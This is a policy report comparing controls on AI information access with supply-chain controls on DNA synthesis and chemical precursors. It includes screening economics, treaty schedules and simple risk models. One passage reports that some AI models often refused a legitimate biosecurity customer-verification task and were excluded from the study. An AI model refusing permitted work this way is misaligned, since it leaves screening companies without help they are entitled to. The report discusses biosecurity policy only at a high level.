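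IFP concedes much of this, describing live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint because modifying an existing pathogen is far easier than building one from its genome. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program already requires government authorisation to possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. This should hinder an outsider who asks a laboratory for a sample, but an insider may already have authorisation.

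Ready-made genetic material is another partial gap in screening. Non-profit repositories supply it to researchers, and academic laboratories share it with one another. Screening guidance has traditionally covered only custom-made DNA, so these transfers have relied mostly on informal checks. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, published in July 2026, describes expert discussions in which participants generally supported customer screening for material from the most dangerous viruses, including material from repositories and other laboratories. They disagreed about how many viruses to include.

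How much these alternatives weaken the case for DNA as a chokepoint depends on the attacker. Someone with no laboratory connections who wants an engineered virus, or one that no longer circulates, has few options besides synthetic DNA. Screening may not hinder a trained microbiologist with access to a pathogen collection, and it does not affect chemical attacks. DNA is therefore a strong chokepoint for one group of threats, which includes some of the worst.

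### Screening as a voluntary practice

Companies began screening before any government asked them to. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, one early DNA company tested software that compared orders with the genomes of officially listed pathogens. In 2006 seven companies formed a consortium and worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders, but the group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

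Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009. Its members agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, and complying with the law. One aim was to stop buyers refused by one company from ordering from another. The US government issued its own guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary, and a 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a US genomics research centre, found widespread compliance. By 2017 the consortium had a shared database of regulated pathogens, and its members had agreed to supply DNA from those pathogens only to genuine research institutions.

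The consortium now has more than 40 members, according to Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer. Its members include some of the largest Chinese providers, although China has no national screening policy. Mehta and Hopkins say that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, add that many providers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit mandate to screen.

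Tests of DNA suppliers have found serious gaps in their screening, though the industry disputes how researchers conducted one of the tests.

### Why screening can cost a company business

A DNA supplier that screens orders and customers has to pay staff to do it, delays some orders and occasionally turns a customer away. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA manufacturer, calls the present arrangement largely an honour system. He warns that a competitor that skips the checks may win the order.

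Customer checks account for most of the expense. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites the following estimates.

| | Sequence check | Customer check |
|---|---|---|
| Average gene-length order | £0.10 | £0.95 |
| Order flagged by the sequence check | £0.53 | £73 |

A typical gene-length order sells for $70 to $210, according to IFP, so investigating one flagged order could cost most of what the customer paid. The problem has grown because DNA has become cheaper while expert labour has not.

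Screening mostly benefits the public. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a company may reasonably think its next order is very unlikely to be the first. If an attack did happen, investigators might struggle to trace the DNA to its maker unless the maker had kept good records. A company that screens therefore pays to prevent a harm for which it might never be blamed. Screening does give it some protection from liability and scandal, and one disaster could damage the whole industry, but a company that doesn't screen still benefits from the caution of those that do.

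AI could make the checks cheaper. Acelas and colleagues had five language models and two human experts verify 41 customers, using real researchers' profiles and simulated orders. The best model correctly decided whether to raise a concern in 90.2% of cases, compared with 89.0% for the humans. Its checks cost $1.18 per customer, including a human's final review, while the human-only process cost $14.04. The study was small, and the two experts were among its co-authors. It tested how well the models gathered information and left the decision to ship to a person.

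The researchers also had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these models frequently refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Safeguards meant to keep AI from helping attackers were obstructing a check on who could buy dangerous DNA. Developers could probably fix this by giving verified screening companies different access, but AI safeguards and DNA screening seem to need some coordination.

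Cheaper checks would reduce, but not remove, the advantage companies gain by not screening. Many responsible companies therefore want governments to make screening compulsory for everyone. Their motives are both commercial and public-spirited, and Mehta and Hopkins caution that regulation can favour large firms because they can comply more easily. Free screening software and shared verification services would reduce that problem.

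National rules can also push business abroad. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology warned that American legislation alone could drive customers and providers towards countries without such rules (NSCEB, 2024). Purchasing requirements may counteract this. IFP spoke to at least one German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. The United States adopted such a purchasing rule in November 2026, but it applies only to federally funded science (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

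Requiring companies to screen does not ensure that they screen well. An earlier US framework, from 2024, let providers vouch for their own compliance. Gammack and IFP both call for audits. These would also help honest companies by exposing competitors that claimed to screen but did so badly.

### Extending the checks to laboratory services

Some newer proposals concern companies that sell laboratory work. A contract research organisation carries out experiments for clients, and a cloud laboratory lets customers run experiments remotely on automated equipment. Either could supply the hands-on skill that a person with an AI-generated plan lacks. By that point, information controls would already have failed, and the laboratory might be the last business able to refuse the work.

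The 2024 US framework extended DNA screening to contract and cloud laboratories that provide synthetic DNA, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. IFP has since proposed treating these laboratories as separate chokepoints. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues announced a Sentinel Bio programme that covers them along with live pathogens and plasmids, the small rings of DNA that laboratories copy and exchange. Sentinel Bio also wants better ways to pass warning signs to law enforcement, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

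A laboratory could check its clients much as a DNA company does, by verifying who they are, where they work and why they want the experiment. It should have more information than a DNA company, because its staff need to know something about the work to do it. But a client can still describe a project misleadingly, and few people may look at each job if the equipment is highly automated. Proposals for such checks are recent, and there is little evidence yet on how well they would work.

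IFP also suggests that a researcher could prove their legitimacy once and use the same credential with several DNA companies and AI platforms. The biologist at the small university would no longer have to explain herself to each supplier. But someone who obtained the credential dishonestly could use it to get past both an AI developer's checks and a DNA company's customer screening.

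## How precursor chemicals are controlled

Governments control the ingredients of chemical weapons through mostly compulsory rules that are older than DNA screening, which does not cover these chemicals. A treaty limits what countries may make and trade, and export licences cover sensitive shipments abroad. National laws cover domestic buyers and security at sites that hold dangerous chemicals.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules

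The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, so the Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

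| Schedule | What puts a chemical on it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past use as a weapon or high potential for it, with little or no peaceful use | A country may hold one tonne in total, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Inspectors monitor the facilities that make it. |
| 2 | Significant risk as a weapon or precursor, without large-scale commercial production | Sites declare what they make, process or use above set amounts. Inspectors visit the larger sites. Members may not trade it with non-members. |
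| 3 | Past use as a weapon or importance as a precursor, with large-scale commercial production | Sites declare production above 30 tonnes a year. Inspectors visit a selection of the largest. Buyers in non-member countries need an official end-use certificate. |

Companies send their figures to a national authority, which passes them to the OPCW. In Britain, for example, a site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year must declare it, under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance. OPCW inspectors then visit plants and compare what they find with what the country declared. A government can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, though none did in the Convention's first 25 years.

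These thresholds are suited to detecting government weapons programmes. A quantity that matters to a small group may be far below the amount a country must declare, so the treaty relies on each member to police its own residents. It requires members to make its prohibitions part of their criminal law.

The transfer limits also restrict less trade than they once did. According to a WTO publication, they cover only the scheduled chemicals, and some of the strictest apply to trade with countries outside the Convention. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still outside it. Sales of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members depend mostly on national licensing.

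Declarations could still reveal something odd, such as an export that one country reports but the receiving country does not. But the OPCW cannot easily search them. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, says that nearly a third of the roughly 90 countries submitting declarations use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten. Declarations run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, and staff have to type in the non-standard ones. The advisers recommend an AI system to extract the data, with experts approving each record. This would improve a supply-chain control without restricting anyone's access to AI.

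### Banning a purpose

The schedules determine what countries must declare, but the prohibition is much broader. Under the general purpose criterion, it covers any toxic chemical or precursor, listed or unlisted, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose.

*Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's workplace safety department (DOSH), lists the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Armed forces may use chemicals in ways that do not rely on their toxicity to harm people, and police may use riot-control agents.

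Chlorine shows why the criterion is needed. Water companies use it to disinfect drinking water, and it is on none of the three schedules, yet releasing it to kill people violates the Convention. The toxin epibatidine is also unscheduled, and using it to kill people also violates the Convention. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* says it is highly likely that Russia used epibatidine to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024.

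Because the prohibition depends on purpose, nobody can escape it by inventing a new chemical. But a supplier cannot see a buyer's purpose, just as an AI developer cannot see why someone asks a chemistry question. Although the criterion gives prosecutors a broad offence to charge, it leaves a sales clerk very little to check. For everyday prevention, governments therefore rely on lists of chemicals and on rules about which buyers sellers should check more closely.

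### Export licences and the Australia Group

During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq made chemical weapons with materials bought partly from foreign companies. Several exporting countries responded by restricting sales, but their rules differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia brought the exporters together in 1985 to align their controls. The resulting Australia Group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union.

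Members of the Australia Group agree on common lists and require an export licence for everything on them. The lists include precursors that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not schedule, as well as chemical manufacturing equipment, pathogens, toxins and biological equipment. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its government, which considers the buyer, the stated use and the chance that someone will divert the goods. If one member refuses a sale for weapons reasons, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

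Members also use "catch-all" controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows it may be for a chemical or biological weapon, or if the government has warned the exporter that it may be. These controls bring the general purpose criterion into trade law, but they work only when someone already has grounds for suspicion.

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement without a treaty, so each government makes its own licensing decisions. China and Russia, which both have large chemical industries, are not members. Export licences also don't cover purchases from a supplier in the buyer's own country.

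### Checking buyers inside a country

A government can ban private individuals from having a chemical, require them to get a licence, or allow open sale and ask sellers to report anything suspicious. In Britain, members of the public need a Home Office licence to buy certain poisons and explosives precursors, and sellers must report suspicious transactions in a wider range of products.

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, in force since February 2021, shows how purchase reporting works. It covers chemicals that people could use to make explosives at home, so it is only a model for a possible chemical weapons rule. Private individuals may not possess the most sensitive products above set concentrations, although member states may license some exceptions. Businesses may buy them, but the seller must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep a record of this information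 for 18 months.

Sellers must also watch for warning signs, such as a customer who cannot explain what a product is for or who wants an unusual quantity or combination of products. A seller that judges a transaction suspicious must report it within 24 hours to a national contact point, which must be reachable at all times. This duty covers attempted purchases and applies to online marketplaces as well as shops. Businesses must report significant thefts and losses too.

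Reports of attempted purchases let the authorities link one failed attempt to another. The European rule on reporting is stricter than the US guidance on DNA orders, which makes reporting voluntary.

The scheme relies heavily on the judgement of sales staff, many of whom sell the same products to honest customers all day. A shop assistant has far less time and specialist knowledge than the expert who reviews a flagged DNA order. Online sellers may never speak to the customer.

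### Guarding chemical sites

Purchase checks cannot stop someone who steals a chemical or releases it where a company stores it. From 2007, the United States had a programme to address these risks, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Any facility that held one of about 300 chemicals above a set quantity had to report it to the government, according to the National Association of Manufacturers article *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. The list included chlorine, which the Convention's schedules omit. Officials classed about 3,200 facilities as high-risk, and these had to write and follow a security plan.

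Under the plans, facilities had to have their personnel, and some visitors, checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. This is one of the few supply-chain controls aimed at insiders.

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409–1 to extend it (Axios, 2023), but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate before the summer recess. *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, published by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, says the agency can no longer inspect sites under the programme or make them report their chemicals or follow their security plans. CISA still offers voluntary help.

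The programme has not returned, and GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026), published in September by Congress's auditors, says that high-risk facilities are now responsible for managing their own security risks. CISA's active staff for chemical work fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and the agency has reduced or ended services, including most on-site assessments. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a trade blog, reports that the administration's 2026 budget summary proposed cutting $40.0 million and 178 posts, partly because the programme had ended.

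Companies cannot check the terrorist watchlist themselves. CISA officials and industry representatives told GAO that losing this vetting was the biggest challenge high-risk facilities had faced since the programme ended. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, did not agree, but CISA said in May 2026 that it was exploring whether its existing powers would allow one.

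GAO's findings come largely from interviews, site visits and staffing data. They show that a safeguard is gone but do not measure how much more likely an attack has become. The possible harm is large, since more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a US facility that uses high-risk chemicals.

### Why a chemical order reveals so little

Software can compare the sequence in a DNA order with those of dangerous organisms, but a chemical order usually gives only a name, a purity and a quantity. If the chemical is an ingredient of pesticides, dyes or plastics, the order looks much the same whether the buyer plans to make one of those products or a weapon.

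The more widely industry uses a chemical, the less an order for it reveals about the buyer's purpose. There are very few reasons to order a Schedule 1 chemical, so a request for one is revealing by itself. A request for a Schedule 3 chemical gives the least warning because it may be one of thousands that ordinary manufacturers make in the same week. Schedule 3 chemicals are also available in the greatest quantities.

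The supplier therefore has to consider the context, such as whether the customer has a business that uses the product, whether the amount ordered is sensible, and whether the delivery address fits. These checks should work best against a new customer with no credible use for the chemical.

Governments could lower their thresholds and ask for more reports, but most of the extra reports would concern innocent purchases. Chemical suppliers have no first filter as good as checking a DNA sequence, so they must either investigate many ordinary customers or miss some dangerous ones.

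### Chemicals that are on no list

The Convention's schedules have fewer than 50 numbered entries, but several cover whole families of related chemicals. By the end of 2023, member states had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page of India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC).

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals are slow to change. Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, according to the UK government. The Convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. Until then, the declaration and transfer rules for Schedule 1 did not apply to these agents, although the general purpose criterion already banned them as weapons.

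AI could widen this gap. The OPCW advisers say thousands of potential relatives of known chemical warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. They also warn that AI tools could find ways to make known agents from unscheduled precursors. Controls on specific precursors are weaker if someone can find a substitute, although the substitute may be harder to obtain or work with.

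Under the criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, states can add a chemical to Schedule 1 if its structure and expected properties closely resemble those of a chemical already listed. But someone first has to identify it, and member states have to agree. Adding every conceivable precursor would be impractical because the list would eventually cover much of the ordinary chemical industry.

DNA suppliers hope to avoid a similar problem by predicting what a sequence does. That approach works poorly for precursors. Software might predict that a finished chemical would be toxic, but a precursor can be fairly harmless in itself and dangerous only because of what a chemist could make from it.

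The OPCW's advisers recommend that it use AI to search for these gaps before an attacker does. The AI would map the chemicals related to known agents and look for routes that rely on uncontrolled ingredients. The results could help members decide what to monitor, but they would also be hazardous, so the OPCW would have to guard them closely.

### The OPCW's position on AI

In June 2025, the head of the OPCW (2025) wrote that AI and other enabling technologies were fundamentally reshaping fields such as organic chemistry. The organisation had already set up the working group that produced the 2026 report. The group's 15 members spent 2025 studying the risks of AI and its possible uses in the OPCW's work, and published 16 recommendations in March 2026.

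Their assessment supports controls on both information and materials. They say that making a chemical warfare agent illicitly used to be difficult because it required tacit knowledge, precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. AI planning tools can now help with some of the chemistry and shorten the search for a workable route, but they do not supply the precursors, so precursor controls remain a separate obstacle.

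Automated laboratories could weaken that obstacle. A customer who designs a chemical with AI and sends the work to a remote laboratory may never buy or handle the precursors. The advisers conclude that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then give "only a partial picture". They say these laboratories need to control and record who logs in and what work they submit. The danger is mostly in the future, because automated laboratories are still concentrated in advanced research, and a RAND study that the advisers cite identified only 15 cloud laboratory organisations.

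The advisers' main recommendation about suppliers is that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of companies that sell AI chemistry software, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and make these companies aware of the risks. They also recommend closer ties with AI developers and scientific publishers.

The advisers also recommend developing a list of warning signs of AI misuse for national authorities. The suggested signs include unusual questions on chemistry platforms and purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. Combining these signs could help, because an ambiguous purchase is more worrying if the same person has been asking how to make a nerve agent. But AI companies, chemical suppliers and governments would have to share information about users, and the advisers do not explain how they would do this.

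The report identifies three possible safeguards for the models themselves: vendors could verify who their users are and what they want, block attempts to design especially hazardous chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The proposals draw partly on work on biological tools, and the advisers say only that similar approaches "may be relevant" to chemistry.

The OPCW cannot impose any of this on AI companies because, according to the report, it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it could help write certification standards. It therefore has to persuade AI developers, whereas the Convention gives it legal powers to inspect chemical plants.

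Member states have reacted cautiously. The European Union (2026) welcomed the OPCW's work on AI at a meeting in March. India (2026) took note of the recommendations and stressed cooperation in the peaceful uses of science and fair treatment of all members. Stricter checks on chemistry software could cause friction if scientists in poorer countries found them harder to pass.

In October 2026 the UK urged members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to update the treaty's verification system for new technology, including through the 2028 Review Conference. The next month, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the UK said that AI could "change the nature and prevalence of the threat".

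## What models of the attack path imply

Checks on chatbots, DNA orders and precursor purchases act at different stages of an attack, so comparing them requires a way to combine the stages. The simplest way is to multiply. An attacker has to gain workable knowledge, get the materials, and then make and use the weapon, so the chance of success is

P = k × m × s

Here k is the chance of gaining the knowledge, m is the chance that someone with the knowledge gets the materials, and s is the chance that someone with both succeeds.

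### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson built a model of this kind for biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More*. In it, an actor has to pass N independent steps between forming an intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, which stays low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson also assume that there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

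When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds, so making an easy step slightly harder may achieve little. Montague (2023) notes the original discussion's caveat that its conclusion about which actors are most dangerous might not hold if one step is much harder than the rest.

Because the chances of completing each step are multiplied together, small improvements at several steps can also produce a much larger improvement overall. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) divided an attack into five steps: the idea, acquisition, production, turning the product into a weapon, and delivery. It took scores from an OpenAI experiment in which people wrote answers to a task for each step, half using only the internet and half also using a chatbot, and treated the scores as chances of success. In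 10,000 simulated runs, the average chance of completing all five steps was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. An average improvement of about 28% per step is enough to more than triple the overall chance in this way.

Those percentages are not estimates of real attacks, because writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out, as Walsh acknowledges. OpenAI had also found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbot, and multiplying the results for each step magnifies chance differences as well as real ones.

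### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. In 1,000 attempts, attackers gain workable knowledge in 10%, get the materials in 20% of those, and succeed in 10% of the attempts that remain, which gives 2 successful attacks. If AI raises the share that gain workable knowledge from 10% to 50%, the number of successful attacks rises to 10.

Suppose an information control removes 80% of AI's 40-percentage-point gain, so 18% of attackers still acquire workable knowledge. Suppose also that a supply-chain control halves access to materials.

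| Situation | Gain knowledge | Also get materials | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| AI, no controls | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Information control removes 80% of AI's gain | 180 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Supply-chain control halves access | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Both | 180 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Information control removes only 20% of AI's gain | 420 | 84 | 8.4 |

Information control does better here as long as it works well. If attackers can get much of the same help from open-weight models, as in the last row, halving access to materials prevents far more attacks. The two controls tie when information control removes 62.5% of the gain from AI, since 25% of attackers then have the knowledge and 5 succeed.

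An information control on AI can remove only the risk that AI has added. Even a perfect one would leave the 2 attacks that succeed without AI, whereas a supply-chain control would reduce those as well. Information control can therefore match a supply-chain control that halves access to materials only if AI at least doubles the number of attackers with workable knowledge. If AI raised the share of attackers with that knowledge from 10% to 15%, 3 attacks would succeed without controls, 2 with perfect information control and 1.5 with the supply-chain control.

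Using both controls prevents more attacks than using either alone, but each prevents fewer additional attacks when the other is working. Halving access to materials prevents 5 attacks on its own but only 1.8 when added to the strong information control. If the information control has mostly failed, it prevents 4.2. A supply-chain control is therefore partly insurance against the failure of AI safeguards, and people who expect the safeguards to hold will value it less.

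### When the stages depend on each other

In the example, halving access to materials halves the number of successes no matter who the attackers are. In reality, someone who can do the hardest part of the work can often do the easier parts too.

If attackers differed only in ability, a moderate supply-chain control would be nearly useless. Suppose that, of 1,000 such attackers, the most able 200 could get the materials and the most able 20 could do the laboratory work. A control that reduced the 200 to the most able 100 would stop nobody who would have succeeded, because the top 20 could still get the materials. This is an extreme case of the hardest-step result. But suppliers consider more than ability, and a DNA company that checks customers properly may turn away a gifted biologist with no institutional affiliation.

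It therefore matters which step is hardest. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. He rates getting the materials as a medium obstacle, and both choosing a suitable virus and doing the laboratory work as hard ones. He says the evidence for the hard ratings is limited. The medium rating reflects current DNA screening, which has gaps in coverage. If governments closed those gaps, getting the materials might become hard too.

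Many of the experts Righetti interviewed preferred a "Swiss cheese" model of defence and rejected the idea of a single decisive barrier. In this model, each layer of defence has holes, and an attack has to get through every layer. Losing one layer matters less when the others are strong, and losing several at once multiplies the damage.

People who gain knowledge from AI may also be worse at the other steps of an attack. In the worked example, AI adds 400 people with workable knowledge. If only 5% of them get the materials, and 5% of those succeed, they carry out 1 successful attack. AI then raises the total from 2 to 3 instead of from 2 to 10, and a perfect information control prevents fewer attacks than halving access to materials does.

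AI may also help attackers at later stages, which favours information control. Sandbrink and Righetti both expect that it could help people plan how to obtain materials. Suppose AI raises the share who have the knowledge to 50% and the share who get materials from 20% to 30%. Without controls, 15 attacks succeed. Halving access to materials leaves 7.5. To match that, information control must remove 50% of AI's gains, compared with 62.5% when AI raises only the share with knowledge. AI coaching in the laboratory would also favour information control. An AI developer that blocks advice on evading suppliers' checks also protects the supply-chain control.

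The number of attempts may also change. Righetti assumes that capable AI would double the rate at which people without a doctorate in laboratory biology try to make a virus, but would not change the rate among those who have one. Doubling the number of people who try would double the number who succeed, if their chance of success stayed the same. Either kind of control could discourage some people from trying, but the worked example leaves out this effect because it fixes the number of attempts at 1,000.

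Counting successful attacks also treats them as equally harmful. Walsh defines risk as probability multiplied by consequence, so a control that prevents one epidemic may be worth more than one that prevents several attacks with an agent that doesn't spread. He warns that probability and consequence aren't independent. A more harmful pathogen may be harder to acquire, and an unusually severe outbreak may prompt a faster public health response.

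### Attackers who change route

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security used a much more detailed version of the stage model to rank 28 biological agents by risk. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, the department divided an attack into 17 stages, five of which were opportunities for the authorities to interrupt or detect it. The probabilities at each stage could depend on what had happened earlier, so the department did not have to assume that the stages were independent. This required experts to estimate thousands of probabilities.

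The department also treated attackers' decisions as random events, with a set probability of picking each target or agent. A real attacker who finds one route blocked will look for an easier one, so a defence that seemed strong against the original plan may achieve little. The National Academies concluded that the method would improve if analysts used attacker-defender models, in which the attacker tries to maximise the damage that the defender tries to minimise.

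Switching can change the comparison a good deal. If half of the attackers stopped by the supply-chain control in the worked example find another source that is just as good, the control leaves 7.5 successes instead of 5, and information control has to remove only about 31% of AI's gain to match it. People can also switch chatbots when one refuses them, which is why the example includes a row in which information control removes only 20% of the gain.

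IFP argues that DNA is a chokepoint largely because an attacker engineering a pandemic pathogen has few ways to avoid needing synthetic DNA. A model that gave every material the same chance of substitution would underestimate the value of controlling DNA. It would also overestimate the value of controlling individual precursors if, as the OPCW's advisers fear, AI could suggest routes that avoid them.

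### How much DNA screening is enough

An attacker who needs synthetic DNA may still be able to choose another supplier. Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has spent over 25 years trying to prevent biological misuse, helped model this choice for the IFP report in 2025. The model is a Markov chain, a series of states with a set probability of moving from each to the next.

The model follows one attacker. Fear or law enforcement may end the attempt before the attacker orders any DNA. Otherwise, the attacker can get the DNA by identifying a supplier that does not screen, choosing one at random, or ordering from one whose screening fails. A supplier that catches the order may report it. The attacker then tries again unless law enforcement intervenes or the attacker gives up.

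IFP found that raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers hardly changes an attacker's prospects, but that the benefit rises rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%. It therefore proposes that more than 80% of companies providing synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. IFP says 80% is not a special threshold, since it expects 75% coverage to be much safer than 30% and some risk to remain even at 90%.

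A simplified version with invented figures shows why low coverage helps so little. Suppose that the attacker cannot tell who screens and picks suppliers at random. Suppliers that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, and each refusal has a 30% chance of ending the attempt. If f is the share of dangerous orders that suppliers refuse and q is the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, the attacker's chance of eventually getting the DNA is

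(1 − f) / (1 − f(1 − q))

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the first order succeeds | Chance of eventually succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 94% |
| 50% | 55% | 80% |
| 80% | 28% | 56% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% |

Going from 20% to 50% coverage lowers the attacker's eventual chance of success by 14 percentage points, and going from 50% to 80% lowers it by 24. An attacker whose order fails at low coverage soon finds a supplier that doesn't check, but at high coverage the next order will probably fail too, and each failure gives law enforcement another chance to intervene.

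The acceleration here is gentler than the one IFP describes. IFP's model also varies deterrence and the chance that law enforcement catches the attacker, so its result may partly depend on its assumptions about both. The published curve covers only mail-order gene-length DNA, although IFP says the same method would work for shorter pieces or for collections of live pathogens.

### Deterrence and the weakest link

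One objection is that an attacker needs only one successful purchase, so if one supplier doesn't screen, it makes no difference how carefully the others do.

In the simplified model, the weakest-link objection is correct in two cases. If refusals never end the attempt, q is zero and the attacker's eventual chance of success is 100% at every level of coverage. The same happens if the attacker can identify a supplier that doesn't screen, because they then order there first.

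IFP replies that, besides blocking orders, screening produces records and reports that deter attackers and help catch them. This can work when only some suppliers screen, but attackers must be unable to tell which ones do, a condition IFP calls strategic ambiguity.

IFP's analogy is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that police in American cities began using in the 1980s to track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. IFP says that car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried the device, and that the signal often led police to whole criminal operations.

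The analogy supports the general point about uncertainty, but car thieves steal repeatedly, and an attacker may not need to. If 2% of a city's cars have a transmitter, a thief who steals 100 cars has about an 87% chance of taking at least one that does. An attacker who needs a single order would face only a 2% risk at the same coverage. This fits IFP's own finding that DNA screening needs far higher coverage than LoJack did. An attacker who had to place many orders would face a risk more like the thief's.

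Police can also follow a transmitter after a theft, whereas a DNA supplier that neither screens nor keeps records may leave investigators with nothing to trace. Car thefts are common enough for LoJack's effect to appear in crime statistics, but biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure deterrence this way.

Keeping it unclear which suppliers screen also has drawbacks. IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, because they would also reveal which ones don't. But scientists whose funding requires them to buy from suppliers that screen need to know which ones do. If auditors published the names of careless companies, they would put commercial pressure on those companies but also help attackers. AI could also make it easier to find suppliers that don't screen.

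IFP prefers national mandates because an attacker would have to assume that any supplier in the country might screen orders, even if some break the law. Voluntary screening in other countries would leave the attacker in some doubt about suppliers there too. This seems to be the best answer to the weakest-link objection, provided that suppliers report the orders they refuse and someone acts on the reports. If the rules require screening but not reporting, a refused attacker might risk little by trying again.

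### Which stage should come first

Sandbrink argues for controlling the point where a design becomes physical material because this works regardless of where the design came from. A DNA company can refuse an order whether the customer got the idea from a guarded chatbot, an open-weight model or a library. This control therefore doesn't depend on every AI developer taking the same precautions. Sandbrink wants mandatory checks to cover other synthetic biology services as well as gene synthesis.

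Supporters of this view expect much more from good screening than the halving in the worked example. A paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) estimates that secure and universal DNA screening could reduce unauthorised access more than 100-fold. If every attack needed synthetic DNA, a reduction of that size would cut the 10 successes in the example to 0.1 or fewer, well below what even perfect information control could achieve. However, the estimate assumes universal coverage and would not apply to a pathogen taken from nature or to a chemical weapon.

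The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that society should place its main defences against misuse outside the AI model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Kapoor wrote with many others, applies similar reasoning to biology. It argues that access to information is only an early part of the attack path, and that a chatbot should be judged by the danger it adds beyond existing tools. It calls for researchers to study the whole path, including materials, skills and laboratories, before policymakers rely on tests of what a model knows. At the end of 2024, Kapoor and his co-authors knew of no empirical study that had connected information from language models with success at the later steps.

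This is a good reason to distrust an alarming score on a biology test, but a weaker reason to neglect information control, because a stage can matter a great deal without being sufficient for an attack. In the worked example, AI does nothing for acquisition or production, yet it multiplies successful attacks by five. The later barriers keep the total low but do not reduce AI's proportional effect, unless the people it helps are especially likely to fail at them. The conclusion that AI added little risk was also based on AI models available in 2024.

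Others start from the fact that nobody can take information back once it is public. Sandbrink, who favours screening, accepts that this is true of open-weight models. It is also true of some scientific findings. The GCSP paper warns that identifying a sequenced virus as capable of causing a pandemic would allow more than 1,000 people to assemble it.

The argument is strongest when the danger is uncertain. A developer that keeps a model's weights private for a year can still publish them if the model proves harmless, although a year of open research will have been lost. Publishing can't be undone if the model turns out to be dangerous, and supply-chain controls would then be needed to limit the harm for as long as the model remains useful to attackers. Waiting can therefore be sensible even if the model is probably safe.

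Delaying an open release is worth less if another developer is about to publish something equivalent, since the information will become public anyway. Delay also postpones the benefits of open release, which makes further research easier and can help outsiders understand a model's risks. The case for delay is weaker for a model that stays on a company's own servers, because the company can still tighten the safeguards after release.

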